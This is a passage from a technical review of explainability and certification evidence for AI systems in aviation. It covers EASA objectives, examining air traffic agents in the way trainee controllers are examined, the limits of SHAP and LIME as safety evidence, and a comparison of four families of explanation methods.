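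They found EASA's guidance similar to ordinary practice for aviation software, but judged every explainability objective inapplicable because no crew member interacts with ADIMA. That reasoning fits the ten objectives about users but not the nine about engineers, certifiers and investigators, which EASA expects to apply at every level of AI. EXP-05, for example, requires a system to monitor its inputs, which is largely what the autoencoder does. An investigator looking into a cabin fire would also want a record of the measured curve and ADIMA's identification of the device.

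Explanation methods have a small role in the team's argument under the Overarching Properties. To support innocuity, the property that rules out unacceptable side effects, the team calls for tests with noisy inputs, an analysis of every outlier, and explanation methods to study how sensitive the model is to its inputs.

The argument still has defeaters, because there is no agreed way to show that an ODD is complete, that the test data is sufficient or that developers have thought of every cause of unintended behaviour. Explaining why ADIMA classified one LED as green would not resolve any of these doubts.

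### Examining agents as trainee controllers

Air traffic authorities already license people without being able to inspect how their brains work. Carvell and colleagues applied the same approach to software by adapting the five-month basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees.

Agents can practise on about 30 simulated exercises. In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor grades its safety, control of aircraft, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and writes down the reasons for each grade. A separate assessor then reviews the reports. The agent must be satisfactory in all four areas to pass. The examination does not cover radio communication or human factors.

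To test whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people.

| Agent and date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
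| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, control of aircraft, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Control of aircraft, planning, coordination | Safety |

In their comments on safety, the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent. The agents still failed, because controllers have to *ensure* separation, which means giving aircraft instructions that stay safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The comments list six occasions when Hawk did not do this, which software that only counted losses of separation would have missed.

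The instructors' written reasons also helped the developers, who changed Hawk's rules so that it identified conflicts earlier. Its planning grade then improved. However, the researchers describe only three examination exercises, so the August test probably reused them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to other traffic.

This kind of examination tests the agent's behaviour and needs no explanation from it, but 90 minutes is too short to reveal rare failures. An agent with no losses of separation in that time could still have a true rate as high as two an hour, at 95% confidence. Instructors can reasonably assume that a human trainee who performs well understands the principles, and they can ask the trainee "why did you do that?" An agent might perform well for reasons that would not hold in different traffic, and engineers would have to check any answer it gave against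 its actual calculation.

The case study of the London trial assumes that its reinforcement-learning agent has already passed this examination. Neither Hawk nor Falcon has passed it, and Carvell and colleagues did not test the reinforcement-learning agent.

### Whether explanations can support a safety claim

The best argument for using explanations as evidence is that good test results can have more than one cause. An aircraft detector that is right on 98% of test images may have learned to recognise aircraft, or the kind of sky that usually surrounds them. A faithful explanation can help engineers tell which it has learned, and therefore whether to expect similar results in different weather. In a safety case, an explanation showing that the detector responds to the aircraft would answer the defeater that it relies on a shortcut.

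The main objection is that explanations are much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If SHAP suggests that a network ignores time below 4 miles, an engineer can test this by running the network, so it matters little whether SHAP is always reliable. If SHAP reveals nothing suspicious, there is no equivalent test, and the result is reassuring only if SHAP would probably have revealed an existing fault. Luettig and colleagues note that local methods mainly help with understanding and debugging, and that global ones can overlook unusual cases.

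Some invented numbers show how much reassurance a clean result might provide. Suppose one detector in ten relies on a shortcut, the explanation method exposes 60% of shortcuts, and it wrongly raises suspicion about 5% of sound detectors. After a clean result, the probability of a shortcut is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.045$$

The probability falls from 10% to 4.5%, which is useful but far from enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. The calculation also depends on the 60% figure, which developers could estimate by training copies of the detector with known shortcuts and counting how many the method exposes. Narayan and Martin similarly created faults in a simulated spacecraft, but they tested whether explanations could locate a broken part rather than a flaw in the model.

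Aviation's rules for software tools suggest when a tool that produces explanations should be qualified. Luettig and colleagues explain that DO-330, the standard for software tools, requires developers to qualify a tool if they use it to replace or reduce required work and do not verify its output. EASA recommends a similar principle for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use.

By the same logic, engineers could use SHAP freely to decide what to test next, because the tests would check its suggestions. If an applicant wanted to skip some tests because SHAP had revealed no faults, the applicant would first have to show that SHAP reliably reveals them. This seems a sensible rule for any explanation of a black-box model.

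Readable models can support stronger claims, because a proof about the model applies directly to the alerts that controllers receive.

A safety case might also claim that explanations help controllers reject bad advice. MAHALO and ARTIMATION did not deliberately give controllers bad advice, so an applicant could not use their results to support this claim.

### The four families against users' needs

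| Method | Developers: finding faults | Certifiers: supporting a safety claim | Operators: judging an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic methods | Some evidence. LIME exposed a classifier's reliance on snow, but LIME and SHAP ranked a correct input first in only 27–49% of detected spacecraft faults | No evidence that a clean result makes a hidden fault unlikely | No evidence from trials with pilots or controllers |
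| Readable models | Good evidence. Developers revised Hawk's rules and its grades improved | Good evidence where engineers can check the exact logic, as with the ACAS Xu decision diagrams, even though those are too large to read | Weak evidence. Controllers noticed an overly cautious rule in Hawk, but there was no comparison group |
| Fuzzy logic | Some evidence. Reading the drone take-off rules reveals a likely mistake, but not that the system had no effect on the path | No published proof for ALPHA, although its developers describe a method | No evidence. Özcan and colleagues plan a test with drone operators |
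| Knowledge graphs | Some evidence. Engineers can trace a conclusion to its facts, but missing facts are hard to find | No evidence that a graph is complete enough for a safety-critical task | No evidence. AISA compared situation awareness and did not test explanations |

How much these gaps matter depends on the safety argument. If an independent alarm covers the conflicts that an AI system misses, the applicant may not need evidence that controllers understand the system's explanations. If the applicant relies on controllers to notice bad advice, it does need that evidence, and for most of these methods it would have to run the trials itself.
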